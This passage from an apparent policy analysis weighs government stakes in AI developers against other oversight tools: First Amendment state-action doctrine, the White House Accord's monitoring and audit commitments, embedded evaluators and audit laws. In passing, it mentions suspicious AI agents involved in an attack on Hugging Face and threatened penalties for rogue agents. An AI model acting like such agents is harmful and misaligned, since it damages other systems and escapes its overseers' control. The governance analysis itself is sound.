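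A shareholding would give officials a quieter way to put pressure on a company. When a regulator threatens a company, it often issues a letter or an order that the company can challenge in court. A shareholder who phones the chairman to complain about a chatbot's answers may leave no record, and the chairman may comply because he wants the government's support at the next election of directors. Suspending the government's votes would remove that reason to comply, but the government would still have power over contracts and export licences.

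A government might also **favour the developer it part-owns**. Suppose it owns 5% of OpenAI and awards the company a $1 billion contract, on which OpenAI makes $200 million. The government's share of that profit is $10 million, which is too little to justify buying a worse product. The political motive could be stronger than the financial one, because officials who announced the investment would want it to succeed.

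If the government held equal stakes in all the leading developers, it would lose most of its reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but it would still have a reason to favour both over a start-up in which it owned nothing.

Officials may also own shares personally. Sen reports that Trump owned about 370,000 Nvidia shares at the end of September 2026, which would be worth about $55 million at the $148.10 price Sen gives. The White House told CBS News that independent institutions manage his investments. If the government bought into Nvidia, a decision that raised the share price would benefit both the public and the president, and outsiders could not easily tell which of them he meant to benefit.

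The critics disagree about whether public ownership would speed AI up or slow it down. The American Action Forum expects government directors to slow innovation. Nathan Sanders and Schneier expect the government to clear away regulations and encourage careless use of AI. Both could be right about different owners. A fund that needs income would want more sales, while a minister worried about unemployment would want fewer. A safety advocate might welcome the delay that the American Action Forum objects to.

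The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows how an owner could push for **military use**. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government then labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", and Anthropic went to court. Huddleston and DeHaven point out that the government could have cancelled the contract and chosen another supplier instead.

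A 5% stake would not have let the government change Anthropic's policy, because the trust and the founders choose the directors. At an ordinary company, half the votes could let the government elect a new board, which could drop the restrictions without any public dispute. Sanders's bill includes public safety among its goals, and a president could argue that military use served public safety. With a silent stake, the government could not replace the board this way because it would have no votes.

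### When does a company count as the state?

The First Amendment protects free speech from the government but does not normally restrict private companies. OpenAI can ban a user for his political opinions without violating it. If a court treated OpenAI as part of the state, the First Amendment would apply to the company too.

The leading case is *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995). The artist Michael Lebron wanted to put up a billboard at Penn Station in New York that criticised the Coors brewing family for supporting right-wing causes. Amtrak, the national passenger railway, refused to display it, and Lebron sued. Amtrak argued that it was a private company, and the law that created it did say it was not a government agency.

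The Supreme Court ruled that Amtrak was part of the government for the purposes of the First Amendment. It held that a corporation counts as the state when three conditions are met:

- The government created it by a special law.
- It exists to further governmental objectives.
- The government keeps permanent authority to appoint a majority of its directors.

A 5% stake in OpenAI would not come close to meeting this test. Even the 50% stakes in Sanders's bill might not, because private founders set up the AI companies under ordinary state law. Temporary control is not enough either. In 2017 an appeals court held that the mortgage company Fannie Mae was not part of the government, although a federal agency had been running it since 2008. But Sanders's fund would be permanent and could elect most of the directors at many companies, so a court might extend the test to cover those companies.

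A private company can also count as the state for a single decision if officials forced or strongly encouraged that decision. If a cabinet secretary threatened OpenAI until its chatbot stopped criticising the president, users might have a case, but they would need evidence of the threat.

If a court treated an AI company as the state, its users would gain some rights. The company probably could not ban people for their political opinions, and the Fourth Amendment would limit its searches of their private chats. That limit would partly address Huddleston and DeHaven's fear that a public stake could give the government access to users' data.

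Users might still have no right to politically neutral answers. The First Amendment lets the government express its views, and a court could decide that a state-controlled chatbot's answers were the government's speech. The company would also lose its First Amendment protection against the government, so it could no longer argue that its engineers have a right to decide how a model responds.

Lebron eventually lost. An appeals court let Amtrak reject his work because Amtrak had kept all political advertising off that billboard, whatever the viewpoint. By the same reasoning, a state-controlled chatbot could perhaps refuse to discuss elections with any user, but it could not refuse only supporters of one party.

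### What can governments do without shares?

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). The document is one page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

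Each company promised to monitor its models during training and use, including for attempts to break into other systems. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator both check that the monitoring works. They report to an independent committee of the board, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. The signatories also accept that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law later, according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

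At a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December and to "aim" for each board committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by the end of January.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord does not create a government-appointed auditor or require a particular testing method. So each company can choose an auditor it expects to be lenient. At SpaceX, which owns xAI, Elon Musk controls the votes that elect the directors, so the committee may not be very independent of him. A broken promise could still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive customers, and investors can sue a listed company that misleads them.

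Anthropic and OpenAI have separately pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies. These evaluators could get information much earlier than a shareholder would. Before the attack on Hugging Face, for example, an embedded evaluator might have objected when OpenAI's staff let suspicious AI agents keep running, while a 5% shareholder would have known nothing. But the evaluator could not have ordered OpenAI to stop unless the company had agreed to that in advance.

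Illinois has gone further by passing an audit law for AI developers. A developer can withdraw from the Accord but not from a law that applies to it, and a state can enforce its laws without owning shares. An audit law's effect depends on who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see and what happens after a bad report. Congress could also override a state law.

| Instrument | Which companies it covers | What it can compel | Can it stop a release? | Who can end it |
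|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% in ordinary shares | Those the government invests in | Access to some formal records | No | The government, by selling |
| Consent right | Those that grant one | A wait for the government's approval | Yes, if it names releases | The company and the government together |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Nothing directly | No | Any signatory, for itself |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Only what the company agrees to by contract | Only if the contract allows it | The company, unless the contract prevents it |
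| Audit law | Every developer the law covers | An outside audit | Only if the law allows it | The legislature, or Congress for a state law |

Unlike auditors and evaluators, shareholders can vote against directors, and at a public benefit corporation a large enough holder can sue the board for neglecting its public purpose. Shareholders also receive a share of the profits. But a government can get some enforceable rights by contract without buying shares, as California's attorney general did at OpenAI. It can also punish a company after an accident, and according to Stan, Trump has threatened penalties for rogue AI agents.

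Suppose one of the Accord's signatories still has no working safety committee in February 2027. The White House could criticise the company but could not use the Accord to force it to create a committee. An embedded evaluator could warn the managers, and perhaps the public if the contract allowed it. A public shareholder with 5% could vote against the directors at the next annual meeting, but would probably lose if the founder controlled the votes. A government with a consent right over releases could refuse to approve the next model until the committee met. A law requiring the committee would let a regulator or court order the company to set one up, and would also apply to developers that never signed the Accord.
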